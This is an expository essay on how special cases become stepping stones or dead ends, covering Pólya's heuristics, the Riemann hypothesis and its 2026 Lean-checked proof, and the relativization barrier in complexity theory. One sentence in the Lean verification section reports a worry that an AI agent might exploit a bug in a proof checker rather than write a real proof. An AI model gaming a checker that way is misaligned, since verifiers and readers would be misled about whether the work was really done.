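# When special cases lead to general solutions: lessons from mathematics and complexity theory for AI alignment

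## What counts as a special case, a stepping stone and a dead end

In mathematics, a special case of a problem is the same problem with an extra condition, such as a question about all triangles restricted to right triangles. Researchers who cannot solve a hard problem often solve a special case first. Some of these solutions lead to a general one, while others rely on methods that cannot produce one. The practice is common in mathematics, theoretical computer science and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. For example, an alignment researcher may show that a training method works if no single mistake is very harmful, and hope to remove that condition later.

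After solving an easier version of a problem, a researcher must decide whether to spend the next year or two building on the solution or to start somewhere else. A correct proof does not settle this, because the choice depends on how the easier version relates to the hard one, which nobody has solved yet.

### Restricted results and how they help

A *restricted result* is a result that holds under an added limit on the objects studied, the resources allowed or the strength of the conclusion. Limiting the objects is the familiar kind, as when a proof covers only right triangles. With resources, the easier version of a problem is usually the one that allows more of them. Nobody can trisect an arbitrary angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but Archimedes did it with a ruler that carried two marks. Weakening the conclusion means proving less about the same objects, as when a mathematician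 shows that an equation has a solution without finding it.

A restricted result is a *stepping stone* if its statement or its method is used to solve the general problem. It is a *dead end* if no extension of its method can solve the general problem, even if the result is valuable in other ways.

Using a solved problem's result is different from using its method. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the classic book on problem solving, the mathematician George Pólya had readers ask about each separately when they knew a related solved problem. *Problem Solving via Polya* gives his two questions as "Could you use its result?" and "Could you use its method?"

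An example of the first is the theorem that the average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean. Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox*, a web collection of such examples, lists it among the theorems whose special case directly implies the general one. If we have proved it for four numbers, we can prove it for three numbers a, b and c by adding their average, m, as a fourth. The average of the four is still m, so the theorem for four gives abcm ≤ m⁴. Dividing by m leaves abc ≤ m³, which is the theorem for three. This argument uses only the result for four numbers, not the details of its proof. The same padding extends a list of any length to the next power of two, where the theorem is easy to prove by averaging in pairs.

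A special case can also help by providing a method that generalizes. The angles of a convex pentagon add up to 540 degrees, because lines from one corner cut it into three triangles. A hexagon has a different total, but the same method works for a convex polygon with any number n of sides and gives (n − 2) × 180 degrees. Pólya called a case like the pentagon a representative special case, and warned that it should have no simplification of its own that could mislead.

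An *impossibility result* is a theorem that no method can achieve a goal under stated conditions. For example, dominoes cannot exactly cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corner squares. Those corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one square of each colour.

If we remove the two neighbours of one corner from a full board, plus two other squares of the corner's colour, no domino can cover the corner, so a covering is again impossible. Yet 30 squares of each colour remain, just as on many boards that dominoes can cover. An argument that uses only the colour count gives the same result for all these boards, so it cannot prove that this one has no covering. This is a *barrier*, a theorem that no proof of a specified kind can settle a given problem. Other kinds of proof may still settle it, as the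 argument from the stranded corner does here.

### Hilbert and Pólya on special cases

*Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1900) contains a famous statement of the advice to try the easier problem first. In this lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, David Hilbert set out open problems for the coming century, but first he discussed what to do when a problem is hard to solve. He said one cause of failure is that the mathematician has missed the more general standpoint from which the problem is a single link in a chain of related problems. His example was Ernst Kummer, who invented ideal numbers while trying to prove Fermat's claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in whole numbers, apart from some self-evident cases. Dedekind and Kronecker then generalized ideal numbers, and Hilbert placed the generalized theory at the centre of modern number theory.

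Hilbert, though, thought specialization plays "a still more important part than generalization". He suggested that when mathematicians search in vain, it is perhaps in most cases because they have left simpler problems unsolved or half solved. Everything then depends on finding those simpler problems and solving them with "concepts capable of generalization". Most of the difficulty is in recognizing such concepts. Hilbert gave no test for doing so beforehand, and earlier in the same lecture he had conceded that judging the value of a problem in advance is difficult and often impossible.

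He also allowed that a problem may have no solution in the sense intended, in which case the task becomes to prove that. This happened with squaring the circle and with the search for a formula in radicals (roots and ordinary arithmetic) for equations of the fifth degree. Formulas of that kind do solve equations of degrees two, three and four, but they were dead ends as steps towards a formula for degree five.

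Pólya gave the subject its vocabulary in *How to Solve It* and, at greater length, in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). Generalization passes from a set of objects to a larger set that contains it, either by turning a constant into a variable (from triangles to polygons with n sides) or by lifting a restriction (from acute angles to all angles). Specialization goes the opposite way. Analogy is a looser relation. For example, a tetrahedron in space is analogous to a triangle in the plane because each has the fewest flat sides that can enclose anything. Pólya was careful not to treat a run of special cases as proof. Fermat saw that 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, the first terms of a sequence, are all prime and felt sure that the rest were too, but Euler found that the next term is divisible by 641.

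One of Pólya's introductory problems is to construct, with compass and straightedge, a square inside a given triangle so that all four corners lie on the triangle's sides. He first drops part of the condition and asks for only three corners on the sides, which is easy. We pick a point low on the left side, draw a perpendicular from it to the base, and complete the square to the right. The fourth corner lies inside the triangle. Different starting points give larger and smaller squares, all scaled from the triangle's bottom left vertex, so their fourth corners all lie on one straight line through that vertex. The point where this line meets the triangle's right side is the fourth corner of the square we want.

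Somebody else might have limited the objects instead and begun with a right triangle, with the right angle at the bottom left. The solution is then even shorter, because the bisector of the right angle meets the opposite side at the corner of the square. This bisector is the line that the loose corner traces when the angle is 90 degrees, so the person had found the general method but described it too narrowly. Described as "bisect the angle", the method fails for any other angle and looks like a dead end. A failed attempt to extend a method is therefore weak evidence that no extension exists, at least until someone has tried describing the method differently.

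Pólya also noticed that a more general problem can be easier to solve than a special case of it. He called this the inventor's paradox: "The more ambitious plan may have more chances of success." Cut the Knot also quotes his proviso that the plan must rest on some vision of things beyond those immediately present, and not on mere pretension. One of the site's examples is the inequality 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < 2. The natural attempt is induction, which means assuming the claim for n and deriving it for n + 1. This fails because a sum known only to be below 2 might exceed 2 when the next term is added. The stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n is easier to prove, because each step can assume a tighter bound. It holds for n = 1, and the next term, 1/(n + 1)², is smaller than 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so the new sum is below 2 − 1/(n + 1).

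Pólya's proof of the Pythagorean theorem uses both generalization and specialization. Following Euclid, he replaced the squares on the sides of a right triangle with any three similar shapes. This multiplies all three areas by the same factor, so if the theorem holds for one shape, it holds for every shape, including squares. He then chose a shape for which the theorem is easier to prove than for squares, the right triangle itself. The altitude to the hypotenuse cuts the triangle into two smaller triangles that are similar to the whole and have its legs as their longest sides. Their areas add up to the area of the whole, which proves the theorem.

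### Why the advice is hard to follow

If the choice of special case matters that much, the advice to "try a special case" gives little guidance. Alan Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* reviews attempts to teach students Pólya's problem-solving strategies, which include this one. Mathematicians recognized the strategies from their own work, but through the 1970s there was little evidence that teaching them helped, and two studies found that students did not transfer them to new domains. Schoenfeld concluded that Pólya's descriptions were detailed enough for readers to recognize the strategies in use, but not for newcomers to carry them out.

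He made the point with three problems that all yield to special cases:

- Find a formula for the sum of k/(k + 1)! from k = 1 to n. Here it helps to try n = 1, 2, 3 in turn. The sums are 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, and the pattern is hard to miss.
- Find how the roots of a polynomial change when its coefficients are written in reverse order. Trying n = 1, 2, 3 can lead to a wild goose chase. The useful cases are polynomials that factor easily, such as (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2), and they reveal that the roots turn into their reciprocals.
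- Decide whether a sequence converges if each term is the average of the two before it. The useful move is to start from 0 and 1, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, closing in on 2/3.

Each problem represents a large class of problems with its own special-case strategy, and Schoenfeld thought one could find a dozen more such strategies. A student who hears only the label they share still has to guess which strategy to use.

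More specific advice did better in an earlier teaching experiment. In *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, Schoenfeld (1979) worked with seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley. All of them spent the same time on the same 20 practice problems and saw the same solutions. Four students, chosen at random, also had a list of five strategies and notes showing where each solution used one. The strategies came with cues, such as "If there is an integer parameter, look for an inductive argument." These four practised one strategy per session, and during the final test they heard a reminder every five minutes to look at the list. Between them they completely solved 4 of 20 test problems before the training and 13 of 20 after it. The other three students solved 5 of 15 before and 5 of 15 after.

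The study had only seven students, and Schoenfeld picked test problems on which the listed strategies would work, so the results don't show how the students would have done on a problem of unknown type. They do suggest that seeing good solutions taught the control group little about when to use them. Foster (2023) goes further in *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum*, proposing that schools replace general strategies with tactics tied to particular content. Working mathematicians have picked up many cues about when to use a strategy over the years, often without naming them. Alignment researchers have had less time to do this because their field is young.

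### The basic notions of complexity theory

Some of the best-documented stepping stones and dead ends come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a computation needs. *P* is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a chain of friendships links two people in a social network is in P. An algorithm can mark the first person's friends, then those friends' friends, and so on until it finds no new people, and then check whether the second person is marked.

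*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, anyone can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way of finding the list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. (The formal problem, Clique, takes the size of the group as part of the input.)

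A *reduction* is an argument that a solution to one problem yields a solution to another. For example, you can find 300 people who are all strangers to one another by swapping friends and non-friends throughout the network and running a clique-finder on the result. Reductions connect Clique with tens of thousands of other problems, including colouring a map with three colours, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all.

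A *circuit* is a network of simple gates that computes a function of a fixed number of inputs, and its size is its number of gates. For example, the four-gate circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) tests whether exactly one of x and y is true. Every polynomial-time algorithm translates into circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. A proof that Clique needs circuits of more than polynomial size would therefore imply that P and NP differ.

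Such a proof would be a *lower bound*, a proof that a task needs at least a given amount of some resource, such as time or circuit size. For example, five items can stand in 120 different orders, and six yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only 64, so sorting five items takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case. This result is itself restricted to algorithms that work by comparing items. It doesn't apply to a program that sorts small whole numbers by counting how often each one occurs.

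An *oracle* is an imagined subroutine that answers membership questions about a fixed set in one step. Suppose a program has an oracle that determines whether a given network contains a group of 300 mutual friends. The program can then find such a group quickly by deleting users one at a time, querying the oracle after each deletion to check whether a group remains, and putting the user back if none does. The users left at the end are the group.

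*Diagonalization* means building an object that differs from every member of a list. Georg Cantor used it on infinite rows of 0s and 1s. Given any numbered list of such rows, he built a new row whose first digit differs from the first digit of row one, whose second digit differs from the second digit of row two, and so on, so the new row cannot be on the list. Complexity theorists do the same with a list of all programs that run within some time limit. They design a problem that every program on the list gets wrong at least once. This is how they proved that computers with more time can solve more problems.

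P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had made it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P and NP differ and that he will not live to see a proof, by human or machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. The comparison is fair about the size of the task, but complexity theorists have also proved barriers against whole families of arguments that might settle P versus NP, including plain diagonalization.

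## The Riemann hypothesis: the function field case and the counting of zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about the zeros of one function, and through them about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with Claude, the company's AI model. Before then, mathematicians had made partial progress in two main ways. Some proved the analogous statement for curves over finite fields. Others studied Riemann's own function and proved that a growing share of its zeros lie where he expected. The 2026 proof grew out of the work on curves, and there is little sign that the counting of zeros contributed to it.

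### What Riemann conjectured

Riemann's zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Leonhard Euler had already found that it equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for every prime p. Multiplying out the factors gives each term 1/nˢ exactly once, because each whole number n has only one factorization into primes. The sum converges only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and infinitely many more in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

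These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its estimate. A standard estimate gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a zero with real part b causes errors of about xᵇ in the estimate for primes up to x. If every zero has real part 1/2, the error stays at or below roughly √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. A single zero with real part 0.9 would repeatedly cause far larger errors as x grows.

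### The same hypothesis for curves

The field of five elements consists of the numbers 0 to 4, with arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 5. We find the points of the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 over this field by trying each x and looking for values of y whose square equals the right-hand side.

| x | x³ + x + 1 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
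| 3 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

That makes eight points, and geometers add one more "at infinity", for a total of nine. Half of the nonzero numbers in the field are squares, and each of those has two square roots, so we expect one y for each x on average. With the point at infinity, the expected total is six. For a curve of this type over a field of q elements, the number of points differs from q + 1 by at most 2√q. Here the difference is 3, and the limit is 2√5, about 4.47.

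This bound is the Riemann hypothesis for the curve. The curve has its own zeta function, a product over objects that behave like primes. For a line, the simplest curve, these objects are essentially the polynomials that do not factor. Mathematicians call this the function field case because polynomials and their ratios take the place of whole numbers and fractions.

*The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (Milne, 2015) relates the zeros to the number of points. A finite list of complex numbers determines all the zeros, and the number of points is q + 1 minus the sum of the list. The hypothesis is that each number on the list has absolute value √q. Our curve has q = 5 and 9 points, and its list has two numbers. Their sum is −3, because 6 − (−3) = 9, and their product is always q, so they are the roots of a² + 3a + 5 = 0. These are (−3 ± √−11)/2, and both have absolute value √5. The zeta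 function is zero where 5ˢ equals one of them, so s has real part 1/2. If the curve had 11 points, the equation would be a² + 5a + 5 = 0, with roots of about −1.38 and −3.62, and the zeros would not have real part 1/2.

The same two numbers also determine the count over larger fields. Over the field of 25 elements, the number of points is 26 minus the sum of their squares. That sum is −1, so the curve has 27 points.

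Emil Artin introduced zeta functions of this kind in his 1921 thesis. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved the hypothesis for elliptic curves, the type in our example. His second proof uses the Frobenius map, which raises both coordinates of a point to the power q. The map leaves a point in place exactly when both coordinates belong to the field of q elements, so we can count the curve's points over that field by counting the points that do not move.

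Points on an elliptic curve can be added, so for any whole numbers m and n we can form a map that sends a point to m times itself minus n times its image under Frobenius. The degree of this map, roughly the number of points it sends to the same place, is m² + cmn + qn², where c is the number of points on the curve minus q + 1. A degree is never negative, but if c² were larger than 4q, some choice of m and n would make this expression negative. So |c| is at most 2√q.

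For more complicated curves, Max Deuring saw that the argument would need correspondences, which are like maps but can send a point to several points. In 1940, André Weil announced a proof for all curves in a three-page note written in a French military prison, but it depended on a lemma he had not proved. The next year he announced a second proof, which uses the surface whose points are pairs of points on the curve. It again relied on the fact that a certain quantity cannot be negative. To make the argument rigorous, Weil had to rewrite the foundations of algebraic geometry.

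Weil then conjectured a version for shapes of any dimension. Alexander Grothendieck hoped to prove it by extending Weil's positivity argument, and formulated the "standard conjectures" that this would require. Pierre Deligne proved Weil's conjecture in 1973 without them, using Grothendieck's other tools and an idea from the theory of modular forms. Weil's work on curves had suggested the right general statement, but Deligne's proof did not use the central argument from that work.

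### Stepanov's method

Weil had proved the hypothesis for all curves decades earlier, but in 1969 Sergei Stepanov gave a much more elementary proof for many of them. By 1973 Wolfgang Schmidt and Enrico Bombieri had extended Stepanov's method to all curves.

Take a curve y² = f(x), where f is a cubic, over the field of p elements for a large prime p. Let N be the number of values of x for which f(x) is a nonzero square. Each such x gives two points on the curve, so the aim is to show that N is at most p/2 plus some constant times √p.

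Stepanov starts from the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. If a nonzero polynomial R of degree D has a root of order M at each of the N values, then N is at most D/M. Finding such an R with degree only slightly more than Mp/2 would therefore give the bound.

1. Let g(x) be f(x) raised to the power (p − 1)/2. By a theorem of Euler's, g(x) equals 1 exactly when f(x) is a nonzero square.
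2. Write R as a sum of terms r(x)(xᵖ)ʲ and s(x)g(x)(xᵖ)ʲ, multiplied by a power of f that keeps later steps free of fractions. Here j runs from 0 to J − 1, and the r's and s's are polynomials of degree up to about p/2 with coefficients still to choose.
3. R has a root of order M wherever R and its first M − 1 derivatives are all zero. The derivative of xᵖ is p times a power of x, and p equals 0 in this field, so xᵖ behaves like a constant under differentiation.
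4. At every element of the field xᵖ equals x, and at the N values g equals 1. After differentiating, we can make both substitutions. A polynomial of enormous degree then shrinks to one of degree slightly above p/2.
5. Choose the coefficients so that each shrunken polynomial is zero everywhere. This takes about p/2 linear equations for each of the M orders, or Mp/2 in all. There are about Jp coefficients to choose, so if J is slightly larger than M/2, the equations have a solution in which not all the coefficients are zero.

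The degree of R is Mp/2 plus a constant times p. Dividing by M shows that N is at most p/2 plus a constant times p/M. The equations remain solvable for M up to about √p, and taking M that large gives the error of √p. With M = 1 the error would be as large as p, making the bound useless. The proof also uses the fact that the terms of R do not cancel one another, which follows from their degrees.

Repeating the argument for the values where g equals −1 gives a matching lower bound. The constant is worse than Hasse's, but any constant is enough. With a modified derivative, the method also works over the larger fields, and if one of the numbers on Milne's list had absolute value above √q, its powers would eventually break any bound of this form. None can have absolute value below √q either, because a symmetry of the zeta function pairs each number a with q/a.

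### What the integers seemed to lack

Whole numbers resemble polynomials in many ways. For example, 50 = 2 × 5² is divisible by 5 twice, much as (x − 2)² has a double root at 2. But nobody can differentiate whole numbers in the usual sense. Suppose every whole number had a derivative that obeyed the usual sum and product rules. Since 1 = 1 × 1, the product rule would make the derivative of 1 equal to twice itself, so it would be 0. Every other whole number is a sum of 1s or the negative of such a sum, so its derivative would also be 0. We therefore couldn't use the derivative to tell whether a number is divisible by 5 once or twice.

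The older proofs have similar problems when carried over to the integers. No map on the integers does what Frobenius does for a curve, and when applied to the integers, the construction behind Weil's surface of pairs gives back only the integers. There is also no sequence of larger fields over which to improve a weak bound.

For a curve, the numbers on Milne's list are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix that describes the Frobenius map. The zeta function's zeros are spaced much like the eigenvalues of large random matrices, which led many mathematicians to suspect that a similar object underlies them. However, the comparison works only after rescaling the zeros, because they become denser higher up the line. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, treats the need for rescaling as a sign that the zeta function still has no genuine model of this kind.

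All this explained why the proofs for curves did not carry over directly, but nobody had proved a barrier against adapting them.

### Counting the zeros on the line

The second approach keeps Riemann's function and weakens the conclusion. Mathematicians count the zeros in the strip up to some height T and try to prove that as large a share of them as possible is on the line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line, but their share of the total could still tend to zero as T grows. In 1942 Atle Selberg proved that the share stays above some positive number. Norman Levinson raised the proven minimum to one third in 1974, and Brian Conrey to two fifths in 1989.

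Selberg, Levinson and Conrey all multiplied the zeta function by a mollifier, a sum that damps its highest peaks. Without it, a few peaks would dominate the averages on which the method depends. Conrey improved on earlier results by proving that a longer mollifier works. Over the next three decades, mathematicians raised the record by less than two percentage points, to 41.6%.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the bound to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. This attempt didn't prove the hypothesis either, but it produced the new bound.

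In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. It used a quadratic form due to Weil, in which zeros on the line give positive directions and zeros off the line give negative ones.

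Claude then limited the possibilities with an inequality that uses only two kinds of totals. A simpler inequality shows how this can work. If a list of numbers has a positive sum S, and the sum of their squares is Q, then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. For example, if S is 6 and Q is 10, then S²/Q is 3.6, so at least four of the numbers must be positive.

Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Totals of this sort hardly change if a few zeros move off the line, so it is hard to see how the techniques could rule out every exception.

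Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would not rule out exceptions, because 100% here means that the share of zeros up to height T that are on the line approaches 1 as T increases. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares. Squares make up 0.1% of the numbers up to a million and 0.0001% of those up to a trillion, but there are infinitely many of them. The zeta function could likewise have infinitely many zeros off the line, and even one would disprove the hypothesis.

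Another kind of partial result rules out exceptions, but only in part of the strip. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced a proof on October 6, 2026, as one of 377 results. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł estimated that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences. Another number theorist, Alexander Dunn, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

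Within a week, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) used the same strategy to show that Riemann's function and its relatives over all number fields have no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The excluded region is a very thin slice of the strip, but it keeps the same width at every height, whereas earlier zero-free regions narrowed toward zero width as the height increased.

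### The proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions. He released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. It began in a toy setting, apparently function fields, where he had found a new and much simpler proof of the theorem of Weil and Deligne. The proof relied on the signs of certain quantities. He then looked for a situation over the integers where the same ideas might work.

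He also credits a minor item among OpenAI's results, an argument apparently about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would violate the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Another of OpenAI's results was strictly stronger, so a reader interested only in conclusions could have skipped the argument. Alpöge recognized the argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, meaning without roots of high order.

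The remaining problem was to find a replacement for multiplicity over the integers. Alpöge and Claude used automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. They chained many theta lifts together so that each link mimics an extra order of vanishing. Alpöge became confident of success once they had reached multiplicity two this way. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which matches Stepanov's proof, where the order of the roots is about √p.

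The original proof has about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
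- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel (the small program that accepts or rejects proofs) and several independent checkers.

The last check mattered because AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. His new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept false proofs, accepted Alpöge's proof.

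The number theorist Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that also passed the checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length.

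Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and Alpöge chose not to publish it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

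With help from several AI models, Rubinstein is writing a guide to Alpöge's proof for the case of the Riemann zeta function. The second draft, from November 22, has 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from two estimates that follow from published theorems and from what Rubinstein calls the main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. An upper bound can be enough in arguments of this kind because a zero off the critical line would make such a sum too high at some points and too low at others.

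The draft guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so it does not yet give a human reader a complete proof. Lean has verified the whole argument, so the inequality is not in doubt. Rubinstein works through only the simplest case of the construction in full.

In *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, Konstantin Kakaes reported on November 24 that Alpöge's sketch of the argument made no sense to specialists. One told him that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, called the proof enormous and expected it to take some time to digest. From a first look, it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web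 of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with automorphic forms. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the theory involved, and he expects others to find much shorter arguments.

### What the two approaches contributed

The August result on counting zeros probably played no direct part in the proof. Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6 with a determinant in the style of Stepanov, and he describes the central idea in terms of multiplicity. The two projects did share people. Alpöge had checked the August paper with his colleague Ralph Furman, and he thanks both Furman and Sumner. Both projects also drew on Weil's work relating the zeros to the primes, but that work dates from the 1950s. The August work may still have influenced Alpöge in ways he has not described.

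The function field case was a stepping stone, because a method that solved it was adapted to solve the general problem. This happened more than a century after Artin's thesis and 57 years after Stepanov's proof. Weil's theorem was more celebrated, but the method Alpöge credits came from Stepanov, who proved a known result in a different way. A mathematician in 1969 who judged Stepanov's work only by what it established about the hypothesis would have seen no progress.

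Mathematicians could also say fairly precisely what was missing. Stepanov's proof uses derivatives to produce the high-order roots it needs, and the integers have no derivative. Researchers therefore knew to look for a replacement, but not whether one existed. The short argument that every whole number has derivative 0 rules out only a literal copy of Stepanov's method. The replacement was in the theory of automorphic forms, much of which mathematicians developed after 1969.

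Counting zeros gave a rising figure that the function field case lacked, the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the critical line. Even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a limiting proportion of 100% still allows exceptions. The counting methods may not be a dead end, since nobody has ruled out extending them to a proof. But as far as its published history shows, the proof did not need them.

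## Relativization: a test that rules out a family of proofs

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that ordinary diagonalization cannot settle whether P equals NP. Their result rules out every argument that would still work if all the computers in it could consult the same oracle. Nobody has proved a similar barrier against counting zeros.

### What diagonalization achieved

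The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, states that computers with more time can solve more problems. To find a problem that takes more than n² steps on inputs of length n, the proof uses a program D whose input is the code of another program M. D runs M on M's own code for n² steps. If M answers yes in that time, D answers no. Otherwise D answers yes. No program that always finishes within n² steps can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own code. D needs some extra time to keep track of the simulation, but n³ steps are enough for long inputs.

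The same argument with 2ⁿ steps in place of n² gives a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. P therefore differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

Suppose that every program has access to the same oracle. Whenever M queries the oracle during the simulation, D makes the same query and passes on the answer. Nothing else in the proof changes, so P differs from EXP with every oracle. A proof *relativizes* if it still works when every program in it is given the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The proof above relativizes because it relies only on the facts that programs can be written as strings and that one program can run another with little slowdown.

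The time hierarchy theorem compares machines of the same kind that have different amounts of time, whereas P versus NP compares different kinds of machine with similar amounts of time. NP is the set of problems that a polynomial-time machine could solve if it could guess. The machine counts as answering yes if at least one possible guess leads to a yes. For example, a guessing machine could find out whether a network has 300 mutual friends by guessing 300 names and checking them.

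### An oracle with which P equals NP

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, found an oracle so powerful that a program with access to it gains nothing from guessing. The oracle solves a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is to decide whether a statement like "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ" is true, where each variable is either true or false and there can be any number of variables. A program can try all the values in turn, reusing the same memory. This problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means every problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time.

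Let A be an oracle for this problem. An ordinary program with a polynomial amount of memory can simulate any guessing machine that uses A. It tries the guesses one at a time and computes the oracle's answers itself. So every problem in NP with oracle A is in PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to the one that A solves, so an ordinary polynomial-time program can solve it with a single query to A. Therefore, P equals NP when both have access to A.

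Baker and colleagues also defined an oracle that answers queries about machines that use the oracle itself. Each query contains a guessing machine, an input and n zeros, and the oracle answers whether the machine accepts the input in fewer than n steps. A machine cannot write a query of n or more symbols in fewer than n steps, so each answer depends only on the answers to shorter queries, and the definition is not circular.

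### An oracle with which P and NP differ

Let B be a set of strings of 0s and 1s. Given an input of length n, the problem is to decide whether B contains any string of length n. A guessing machine with B as its oracle can guess a string and check whether it is in B. An ordinary program seems to have to search through 2ⁿ strings.

To make sure that every ordinary program fails, Baker and colleagues built B in stages, one for each program on a list of all polynomial-time programs. They arranged the list so that program number i always takes fewer than nⁱ + i steps. B starts out empty, and stage i goes as follows:

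1. Choose a length n that is greater than any length the earlier stages could have affected, and large enough that nⁱ + i is less than 2ⁿ.
2. Run program i on the input made up of n zeros, with the strings added to B so far as its oracle.
3. If the program answers yes, add nothing. B will have no strings of length n, so the answer is wrong.
4. If the program answers no, add to B the first string of length n that the program did not query. B now has a string of length n, so the answer is again wrong.

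The last step is possible only if the program left some string of length n unqueried. Each query takes the program at least one step, so it makes fewer than nⁱ + i queries, and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. With i = 3 and n = 10, for example, that is fewer than 1,003 queries for 1,024 strings.

Adding the string does not change what program i does, because the program never queried it. Later stages add only strings longer than 2ⁿ, which are too long for the program to write down within its running time. So program i is still wrong when B is complete. Since this is true of every program on the list, P and NP differ with oracle B.

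### What the two oracles rule out

No relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. A relativizing proof that they differ would also hold with oracle A, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would also hold with oracle B, where they differ.

The theorem leaves room for a proof that settles P versus NP, provided at least one step uses a fact about computation that fails with some oracle. The other steps may still use diagonalization. Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that "ordinary diagonalization methods" would be enough, and suggested studying natural, specific problems instead of relying on more general constructions.

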